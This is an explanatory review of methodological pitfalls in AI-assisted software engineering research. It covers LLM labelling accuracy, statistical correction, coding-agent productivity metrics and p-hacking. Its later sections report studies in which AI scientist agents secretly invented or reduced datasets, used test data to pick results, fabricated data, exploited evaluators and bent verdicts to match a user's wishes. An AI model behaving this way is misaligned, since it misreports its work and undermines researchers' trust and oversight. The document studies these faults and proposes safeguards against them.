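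Westwood showed that this kind of contamination is possible but did not show that it is common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he and others overstate the threat and confuse different risks. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on another analysis, which found that chatbots are not yet infiltrating survey data. Both the reply and the analysis have authors who work for or have advised Prolific, a company that runs a large survey panel and has an interest in the answer. Natalia Pinzón, who studies survey data integrity and was not involved, nevertheless called the analysis rigorous. She sees human fraud as part of a broader problem. Earlier research described by the Association for Psychological Science found that some apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little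 or no English and filled in surveys for money.

De Souza Santos and colleagues judged 49 responses in two software engineering surveys on Prolific to be falsified or AI-generated, mainly because their structure and wording were similar. For example, participants in South Africa and the United States both described a small programming problem, how ChatGPT had helped, and what they had gained from it. But the survey was about using language models at work, so some of the similarity could come from the questions.

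An automated detector rated 38 of the 49 responses as entirely AI-generated, four as partly AI-generated and seven as not AI-generated at all. The researchers still counted those seven as AI-generated because they resembled the others. Nobody knows who wrote the responses, so it is impossible to say how often the researchers or the detector were wrong. The researchers could estimate their false alarm rate by applying the same procedure to answers collected before ChatGPT existed.

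Researchers also can't always tell from the text alone whether an experience was invented or was a real one that a participant described with a model's help. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) examines how participants use models this way and how that use is linked to more uniform answers. Researchers can ask participants whether they used AI to write their answers, though some may not admit it.

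### Sorting open answers

After collecting answers, researchers sort them into categories, a step called coding. In closed coding, the model applies categories that people have defined, while in open coding it suggests the categories itself. Closed coding is easier to test because people can apply the same categories to the same answers and compare the results.

Labelling data with language models can save a lot of money. Baltes and colleagues cite a study in which labelling with GPT-4 took two days and cost about $122, compared with several weeks and $4,508 for crowdworkers. They also describe a study of app reviews that used three models and accepted a label only if a majority agreed on it. This method did slightly better than the best single model.

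Some researchers object to machine coding on principle. In an open letter, 419 qualitative researchers argued that AI should not be used in methods such as reflexive thematic analysis, which treats the researcher's own perspective as part of the interpretation. Showing that a model agrees with human coders would not answer their objection, because these methods don't assume there is one correct coding. The objection is much weaker when the task is to count how many developers complained about a tool's price.

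### How well models label software artefacts

The same methods work for bug reports, code and other software artefacts. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, gave models ten labelling tasks that people had already done. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance,

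which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows average results for six of the tasks, using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Question | Two people | Person and model | Two models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Does a variable's name fit its value? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Is a summary of some code accurate? | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
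| Is the summary concise? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Does a sentence describe a cause and its effect? | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Does a code change fix an automatic warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

On the first three tasks, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. On the last task, two people nearly always gave the same answer, but the models did little better than chance. A task that is easy for trained people can therefore be unsuitable for a model.

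Ahmed and colleagues suggest checking how well several models agree with each other before paying for human labels. If agreement is above 0.5, they recommend letting a model replace one of the human raters. If it is lower, the model should replace a person only on items where its confidence is very high. This check would have flagged the two worst tasks in the table, but models can agree with each other and still disagree with people. On whether summaries were concise, agreement was 0.74 among the models but only 0.21 between the models and people.

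The researchers found that a model could replace one rater in seven of the ten tasks without a statistically significant change in agreement. This saves a third of the human work when each item has three raters, but 9% when it has eleven. For some tasks, the lack of a significant change is weak evidence that the model is good enough. For example, the task on variable names had only 40 items, so even a considerable loss of agreement could have gone undetected.

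These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. *From Brittle to Robust* (2026) describes later work by Senthilkumar and colleagues that found a similar limit on a different task. They used a model's labels to choose starting points for searches that had to balance several goals, such as speed and cost. The labels helped on problems with few variables, but not on complex ones.

### How the choice of model or prompt can reverse a result

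Like a scanner, a labelling model may make more errors in one group than in another, which can reverse a conclusion even when average agreement is good. Suppose two projects each have 10,000 bug reports, with 1,000 about security in project A and 1,200 in project B, and assume the model produces no false positives. Project B's reports are shorter, and with the first prompt the model identifies 95% of the security reports in A but only 60% in B. It therefore counts 950 in A and 720 in B, so A wrongly appears to have more. With a second prompt it identifies 90% in both projects and counts 900 in A and 1,080 in B, which puts them in the correct order.

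| Source of the labels | Project A | Project B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct labels | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| First prompt | 950 | 720 |
| Second prompt | 900 | 1,080 |

The first prompt makes A look worse, and the difference is highly statistically significant. Labelling more reports would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors occur. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and different prompts, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They compared each conclusion with the one that followed from the human labels, and counted it as wrong if it reported an effect that didn't exist, missed a real one or got its direction wrong.

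The conclusions were wrong in about 31% of cases for the best models and about half for the smallest ones. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The error rate ranged from 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for classifying political ideology with some combinations of model and prompt.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the combination of model and prompt after seeing the results. Where no effect existed, at least one combination produced a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses. Where a real difference existed, at least one combination reversed it in 68.3% of cases. These rates reflect deliberate selection, so they are much higher than the rates of accidental error.

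The 31% partly reflects how Baumann and colleagues defined an error. They counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, so if the human labels give 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, the model's result counts as a wrong conclusion even though the two analyses are nearly identical. The error rate was close to 70% for hypotheses near the threshold. The reversed results are more worrying because they can't be dismissed as borderline.

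Better prompts are unlikely to solve the problem. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in error risk, the model's labelling accuracy for 8% and the nature of the task for 21%. Small samples of human labels protected better against false effects. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the rate of false effects was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and machine labels without correcting for the model's errors.

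### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can use a small sample of human labels to correct a count based on a large set of machine labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Like the correction for scanner errors in the previous section, it estimates the error in the model's count, but it does so directly from the differences between human and machine labels.

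Suppose a model labels 10,000 bug reports and classifies 30% as concerning security. People then label a random sample of 500 without seeing the model's answers. They classify 22% as security reports, while the model classifies 29% of the same 500 that way. The model is therefore about 7 points too high, and the corrected estimate is

30% − (29% − 22%) = 23%.

The precision depends on how often the model and the people disagree. Suppose they disagree on 65 of the 500 reports, or 13%. In 50 of these, only the model saw a security problem, and in 15, only the people did. If each difference is −1, 0 or 1, the average is −0.07 and the variance is 0.13 − 0.07² ≈ 0.125. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then

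√(0.125 ÷ 500 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. The first term is the uncertainty in the correction, and the second is the uncertainty in the model's average. The 500 human labels alone would give

√(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 points. The 10,000 machine labels therefore help about as much as 130 additional human labels would. That is a useful saving if a specialist has to read each report, but far less than the number of machine labels might suggest.

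If the disagreement rose above about 17%, this estimate would be less precise than the human labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++ (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), avoids this by giving the model's labels a weight that depends on how informative they are. In the example, the best weight is about 0.58, which gives

22% + 0.58 × (30% − 29%) ≈ 22.6%,

with a standard error of 1.4 points.

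Without correction, the researcher would report 30% with a standard error of 0.5 points. This looks much more precise than the corrected 23% with a standard error of 1.6 points, but it is about 7 points too high. The corrected figure has a realistic margin of error, but the wider margin makes small differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues found this with two related methods, which reduced false effects to the expected rate but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

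The method relies on correct human labels and a random sample. If people check only the reports that are easy for the model to label, they will underestimate its errors. To compare two projects, they need a sample from each.

### Guidelines for studies that use language models

Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, drew up eight guidelines for software engineering studies that use language models. Applied to the study of bug reports, they amount to the following advice:

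1. State that a model labelled the reports and at which point in the study it was used.
2. Report the exact model version and its settings.
3. Describe the prompts and any software around the model.
4. Publish records of the model's inputs and outputs.
5. Compare it with suitable alternatives, such as a keyword search, using appropriate measures.
6. Include an open model as a baseline, so that others can repeat the work even if the commercial model changes.
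7. Check the labels against human judgement.
8. Explain the limitations and what the researchers did about them.

A review of 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences shows why reporting matters. Of these papers, 18 used OpenAI models and provided their code or data. Only five of the 18 studies were complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results.

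The guidelines' "must" rules mostly concern disclosure, while the choice of baselines, validation methods and statistical analyses usually falls under "should". This is sensible for a field with many kinds of studies, but it allows a study to be fully transparent and still use poor labels. Publishing the final prompt also doesn't show how many others the researchers tried, so Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tested.

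## Activity counts, benchmark scores and real outcomes in software work

A researcher who labels every bug report correctly and counts every merged change may still learn little about whether the software got better for its users. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics* (2026) points out that coding agents leave visible traces in software repositories. But whether a customer's problem went away is usually recorded elsewhere, if at all.

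Suppose a team adds a feature that exports invoices. The work has to pass through a chain before anyone benefits:

1. **Code written:** developers or agents produce lines of code and save them in commits, which are small recorded sets of changes.
2. **Changes merged:** the project accepts the change.
3. **Releases:** the team publishes a version that contains the feature.
4. **Use:** customers install that version and export invoices with it.
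5. **Value to users:** the customers save time or make fewer mistakes.

Measures further down the list take longer and cost more to collect. None of the studies below gets past the fourth item, and those that reach it do so only by counting downloads and ratings.

### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers would merge

Maintainers usually require more than passing tests before they merge a change. In March, METR (2026) compared test results with maintainers' decisions on 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark with the flawed tests described earlier. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

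The adjustment matters because maintainers also reject many human-written patches. When METR gave them 47 that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. If they accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. With only 47 patches, the human acceptance rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the model's adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

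Some rejections were about style or the project's coding standards. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

The models had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but this difference was small and not statistically significant when the analysis included only the leading models.

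### A company that set out to double its merged changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

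By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, including ones that nobody merged. That was 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. On the company's measure, which also counts engineers with no output in a given month, the later figure was 2.31 times the earlier one.

The researchers used a difference-in-differences design to separate the effect of AI from other changes. For example, a developer might go from 20 to 30 pull requests a month after adopting an AI tool, while colleagues without it go from 20 to 24. The developer's output rose by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.2, so the tool's estimated effect is a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25. This estimate is correct only if the developer's output would have grown at the same rate as the colleagues' without the tool. In the study, output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports that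 assumption. The assumption would still fail if developers began working differently for another reason in the same month they adopted the tool.

| Comparison | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---:|
| All active developers, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 times |
| Gain linked to AI at April 2026 levels of use (main estimate) | 1.46 times |
| Average gain after adoption, allowing for company-wide changes each month | 1.22 times |
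| Average gain, two methods designed for adoption at different times | 1.14 and 1.18 times |

The main estimate combines a jump of about 12% at adoption with a larger gain that grows as developers use the tools more. The causal evidence is stronger for the jump than for the growth, because productive developers may use AI more. The two estimates in the last row are not significant at the usual 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The data are good evidence that AI raised output at this company, but not that AI alone doubled it.

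Developers who know that management counts pull requests could also split their work into smaller ones. Everyone faced the target from June 2025, but output rose mainly when each developer started using AI, which is evidence against this explanation. The growth of the median pull request from 35 lines to 61 is weaker evidence, because agents may write longer code for the same task. Each half of a split task could then be longer than the whole used to be.

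The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about flat, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But a faulty change is undone only if somebody notices the fault, and people were looking less closely. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A merged change in 2026 was therefore weaker evidence of human approval than one in early 2025. The count also leaves out spending on Claude Code, which rose more than tenfold per pull request between July 2025 and April 2026.

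Merging can mean even less in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people together with AI had no review or comment from anyone but their author. AI authorship may not be the reason. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in 224 organisations reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. A few very active contributors may therefore account for it.

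He and colleagues call their results an "upper envelope" rather than an industry average. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, adopted them early and had many new repositories. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created in 2022 or later, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

### From commits to releases and downloads

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how their output changed after they adopted an AI tool. It compares each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, and who was therefore less likely to be using the same tools without the researchers' knowledge. However, anything else that changed during that year can look like an effect of AI. To check for this, the researchers applied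 the same method to two tools without AI. The larger of the two lasting effects on commits was 23%, far below the 109% they found for interactive agents, so such changes are unlikely to explain most of the result.

The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents work while the developer supervises, and autonomous agents carry out a task alone.

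| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 30% |

Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* repeats the headline result that coding activity rose by up to 180% and releases by only 30%. Both figures are sums of separate estimates, partly from different groups of developers in 2022 and 2025, so no single group showed a rise of 180%. The figure for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. It is fairer to compare it with the rise in commits excluding agents, which was 145%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

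The release estimates also cover fewer people, because they include only developers who had released something shortly before adopting the tool. In the commit analysis, 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters met this condition. Demirer and colleagues found a similar decline along the chain among developers with different levels of earlier activity, so the change of sample probably doesn't explain the decline.

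They attribute the decline to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by

G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Even if A is infinite, G is only about 1.59, so unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most about 59%. For autocomplete, A is 3.28 at the first stage (228% more lines). Applying the formula five times, from lines to releases, gives a 9% rise, close to the 10% in the table. The researchers chose the model's two parameters to fit the autocomplete results, so this agreement is not an independent test. Agents can also help with the later stages directly, and their gains there were mostly larger than the formula predicts.

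Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly stable, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell.

This part of the study has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without AI. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time or way to find them. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, which the researchers take as evidence that people weren't finding apps better suited to them. But if monthly releases double from 50,000 to 100,000, the number with at least ten ratings still rises from 10,500 to 14,000. Some people may well have found a better app without spending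 more time on apps.

The two studies also explain the growing gains differently. He and colleagues link them to developers' accumulated use of AI, but could not separate this from improvements in the models. When they tested an imaginary model release in August 2025, its estimated effect was as large as those of real releases. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the gains of early Claude Code adopters rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Developers' experience with AI was also growing over those months, so neither study can show which explanation is right.

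### METR's randomised trials

Developers in both of these studies chose whether to use AI. In a trial that ran from February to June 2025, METR instead had experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that AI caused the slowdown for those developers, tasks and tools.

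*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that the developers thought AI had sped them up. A survey would therefore have shown a speedup, when AI had in fact slowed them down.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. Even at the time, METR (2025) worried that people would take the result as proof that AI tools were not useful in general. The result is consistent with the small gains that He and colleagues found in older code.

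METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

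Holding tasks back from a trial can make AI appear to save less time than it does. For example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other six, so the average falls to 6.8 hours, a reduction of 32%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the average for the remaining seven falls only to 8.9 hours, a reduction of 11%.

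Random assignment can't correct this, because developers choose the tasks before they are assigned. Afterwards, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup are likely too low.

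METR is considering other designs, including shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. That would reduce bias from how tasks are selected, but even fewer people might agree to take part.

### Measuring at more than one link

He and colleagues advise companies to pair a target metric with other signals. Researchers studying coding tool X from the earlier example could count merged changes every week and record how many new features customers still use three months after release. If only the number of merged changes rises, they know that the gain stops somewhere between merging and use.

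They should decide in advance which measure answers the research question, since one of a dozen measures will often look good by chance.

The researchers also need to recheck periodically that the early measure still predicts the later one. With autocomplete, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%, so releases rose about 0.28 points for every point that commits rose. Among Codex users, commits not made by its autonomous agent rose by 94%, which at the same ratio would predict 27% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose by 0.2%, with a standard error of 4.3 points. The ratio from autocomplete is imprecise, but a researcher who saw this gap should stop using commits as a substitute for releases.

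Such a check has to track what happens to the later outcome when something changes the early measure. Showing that developers with more commits also publish more releases isn't enough, because busy people do more of both (the causal form of Goodhart's law).

### Why early measures are still needed

Early measures are still useful because releases, use and value are slow to appear, vary a lot by chance and depend on many things besides the tool. Most developers publish nothing in a typical week, and downloads also depend on advertising, search rankings and competing products.

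Suppose a trial compares two groups of 50 developers, one with a tool and one without. Without the tool, each developer makes six commits and 0.4 releases a week, roughly the averages for agent users in Demirer and colleagues' data before adoption. If these events occur independently, the trial needs about 430 events of the type being measured in the group without the tool to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise. That takes about a week and a half for commits and five months for releases. Real activity is more uneven, so both would take longer. An effect half as large needs roughly four times as many events, so a trial measuring releases must run much longer still when the tool raises releases less than commits.

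Releases and use take too long to measure for a search loop that needs a score within minutes. Researchers can instead screen versions of a tool by tests and merged changes, much as they screen designs in a fast simulator, and then measure releases and use for only the best few.

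## Analysis choices and selective reporting

Even with a good metric and enough data, a researcher has to decide how to analyse the numbers. In the study of tool X, the researcher could include or exclude developers who were on holiday, and use raw counts of merged changes or their logarithms. The researcher could also compare the results with the previous month, the previous quarter or the same weeks a year earlier, and treat developers as independent in the statistical test or group them by team. These four decisions allow 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 analyses, and a reviewer might accept any of them.

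Analysis choices can change the answer. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Studies like this used to be rare because they needed so many people. One in finance took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) followed its design with 150 agents in about 25 hours for $1,558, or roughly $3.50 per run. At that price, all 24 analyses of tool X would cost about $80.

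Running many analyses does no harm if the researcher reports them all. Trying analyses until one gives a significant result and then reporting only that one is p-hacking. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares this to trying many prompts and reporting one.

### How twenty tests turn 5% into 64%

Suppose tool X has no effect. A single test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

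1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Analyses of the same data are rarely independent, because they share most of the same developers and the same weeks in which results were good by chance. The table shows results for the 20 test statistics when they are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives when there is at least one |
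|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

Correlation between tests lowers the risk of getting at least one false positive, but at a correlation of 0.9 the risk is still three times the nominal 5%. On average, one test in 20 gives a false positive whatever the correlation, so when tests are correlated, fewer sets of tests contain a false positive, but those that do tend to contain several. Six similar analyses that agree may therefore all reflect the same coincidence.

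### Tests of two AI scientist systems

An AI scientist system carries out a whole project, from the idea to the finished paper, so it can select results without its user knowing. Nihar Shah's group at Carnegie Mellon University tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for this behaviour (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025, *The More You Automate, the Less You See*). The group invented a task so that the underlying models could not have memorised it. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. For instance, the rule might require exactly three triangles. The system has to develop a method that predicts whether the rule accepts a string, and write a paper about the method.

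To catch cheating, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test answers. A method that has learned the rule perfectly then scores only 80% or 70%, so a much higher score means something is wrong. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had not looked at the test answers, but the code showed that in these runs and one other, it had invented its own dataset or used only part of the one provided. Agent Laboratory did this in two of 20 runs, and neither paper mentioned it. In the run with invented data, the method scored 66%, below the 70% that a perfect method would get, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem.

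NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. Luo and colleagues make the narrower claim that the agents ran real calculations on invented or reduced data. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was faster training or prototyping. Either practice makes the published results misleading.

A separate experiment tested whether the systems pick the result that looks best on the test data. Both systems score several candidate experiments, then continue with the one that scores best or report it. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates that had the same ranking on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that correctly ignored the test data would not change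 its choice.

| Candidate chosen, by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory: original | Agent Laboratory: reversed | AI Scientist v2: original | AI Scientist v2: reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials, so chance doesn't explain the shift. Both systems let test scores influence the selection, so the test score in the final paper is no longer independent of it. The reversal was artificial, however. In real projects the scores usually agree, and the experiment doesn't show how much real papers exaggerate.

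The systems did not pick flattering metrics. Agent Laboratory's reporting was careless rather than dishonest, since it reported only whichever of the task's two equally valid metrics the instructions listed first, even when that metric was less favourable.

Luo and colleagues then gave a language model equal numbers of research projects with and without these faults. With only the paper, the model flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, so its accuracy was 51%, about chance. With the logs and code too, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones, and its accuracy rose to 74%. The researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand, and they did not test human reviewers.

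After Shah presented the results at a research integrity conference in May 2026, the developers of both systems responded. *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news article, reports that Agent Laboratory co-developer Samuel Schmidgall said the findings deserved serious attention. He said such tools already carry many warnings that people must supervise every step, and agreed that journals should ask for the full logs. Jeff Clune, who co-developed The AI Scientist, said that his team does not advise anyone to publish the output as it is, and that the system watermarks its papers. Readers can learn from a watermark that a machine wrote the paper, but not that it replaced the data. Supervision helps only if the supervisor reads the logs or code, because the problem was not visible in the papers.

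### Newer agents

Both systems ran on models that are now old. More recent studies have tested general-purpose agents with newer models but used different experiments, so we can't tell from them whether the problem has become more or less common.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models from the first half of 2026 or earlier in 33 situations where they could not complete the task honestly. The models committed outright misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (15.6%) and had lesser faults in another 18.6%. When the data file was empty, every model generated data. Given a file with only nine column headings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported on 2,400 rows of sensor readings and drew up a maintenance schedule from them. Removing the pressure to finish from the instructions cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models still invented data just as often, but were more likely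 to admit it. None of the models did anything wrong in the scenarios about choosing favourable metrics or using test data.

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, ran six combinations of agent software and model on 50 ordinary research tasks. An automated detector flagged at least one violation in 299 of the 300 runs, with an average of 13.2 per run. More than half of the flagged violations involved misreporting or exaggerated contributions. In 88% of runs on tasks adapted from machine learning competitions, agents exploited the evaluator or used test files they had been told to leave alone.

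When Siow and colleagues compared the detector with expert annotations of 60 other runs, 87% of its findings were correct. False alarms are therefore unlikely to account for most of the 13, but a project of several hundred steps can easily contain at least one violation. A monitor that gave the agent feedback during the run lowered the average number of violations from 14.9 to 9.4. The same model provided the feedback and proposed the violations for the final count, so the drop may partly reflect agents learning to satisfy that model.

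### The same data, analysed thousands of times

An agent can also reach an unreliable conclusion without inventing or hiding anything. Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents the same ten years of trading data for a large stock fund and asked how six properties of the market had changed.

The agents largely agreed on the quoted spread, the gap between buying and selling prices. The middle half of their estimates spanned 0.43 percentage points a year, compared with 10.7 points for trading volume. Whether agents measured volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in the volume estimates. Those that used dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, since the fund's share price rose over the period. Running more agents would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what "volume" means.

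Other reversals are harder to defend as answers to different questions. Some agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, which is how far one price change predicts the next. They got a typical trend of +1.6% a year if they ignored the sign of the correlation and −0.6% if they kept it.

Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports greatly reduced it among agents that used the same kind of measure, but apparently because they imitated the reports. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If better arguments had persuaded them, they should have moved mostly in one direction.

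Bertran and colleagues studied how AI agents' analyses change when the person instructing them wants a particular answer. They ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four models, and specified the quantity to estimate so that all agents answered the same question. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and explicitly invited others to search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

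The largest gap was on data from METR's first trial of AI coding tools, which was randomized. Random assignment doesn't protect a study against an analyst who tries several ways of comparing the groups.

Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. This is reassuring for researchers who mention what they expect, but less so for those who keep asking an agent to try again. An AI auditor rejected 53% to 57% of the analyses from agents told to seek confirmation, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap in results but did not close it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts and had the fewest analyses rejected. It may have been the best analyst or have judged its own style leniently.

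Sometimes the wording of a prompt changes only what the agent reports. In an experiment described in the blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), confirmatory wording raised the share of verdicts in favour of a hypothesis from 10% to 90%, although the agent's statistical analysis stayed the same. Instructions can also reduce bad behaviour. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), where users pressed coding agents to raise a visible score, an explicit rule against exploiting the score cut the rate of exploitation from 100% to 8.3%.

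### What each remedy catches

To preregister an analysis, a researcher publishes the plan before seeing the results. Readers can then spot any later change of method, provided the plan is detailed enough. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the method that one human team had documented in the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, so the written method had left little room for choice. As with machine labelling, the plan should name the model and the prompt, and if agents run the analysis, it should also state the number of runs. When the data already exist, a researcher can easily fake preregistration by having an agent try many analyses first and then registering the one that gives the preferred result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a study for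 the next language model to be released, which nobody can try out in advance.

Blind analysis hides the result while the analyst makes the choices. In the study of tool X, someone could shuffle the labels that show who used the tool, let the agent settle on a method, and then run that method once with the real labels. This stops the agent from steering towards a particular result, but it can still choose a poor method. Blinding may also fail when the data are well known. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled the published findings of the soccer study instead of analysing the data.

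A complete record of runs reveals discarded analyses and replaced data. The software around the agent should keep this record, because an agent's summary can leave out the same things that its paper does. The record can't include analyses that the researcher ran elsewhere.

Correcting for multiple tests requires that record. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each is tested at the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. If the agent ran 20 independent tests but the paper mentions only five, the researcher would use a 1% level, and the chance of a false positive among all 20 would be 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. When tests are strongly dependent, the correction is stricter than necessary and can miss real effects.

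*Inference after coding agents* (2026) relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the data. Researchers can reset the agent and replay it on resampled versions of the dataset to see how its search affects the result. For example, they could shuffle the labels 200 times, which removes any real effect of tool X, and have the agent repeat the whole study each time. If it reports a significant effect in 60 of the 200 studies, its false positive rate is about 30%, regardless of how many tests it reports running. The method requires 200 extra runs and doesn't account for choices that the researcher made by hand.

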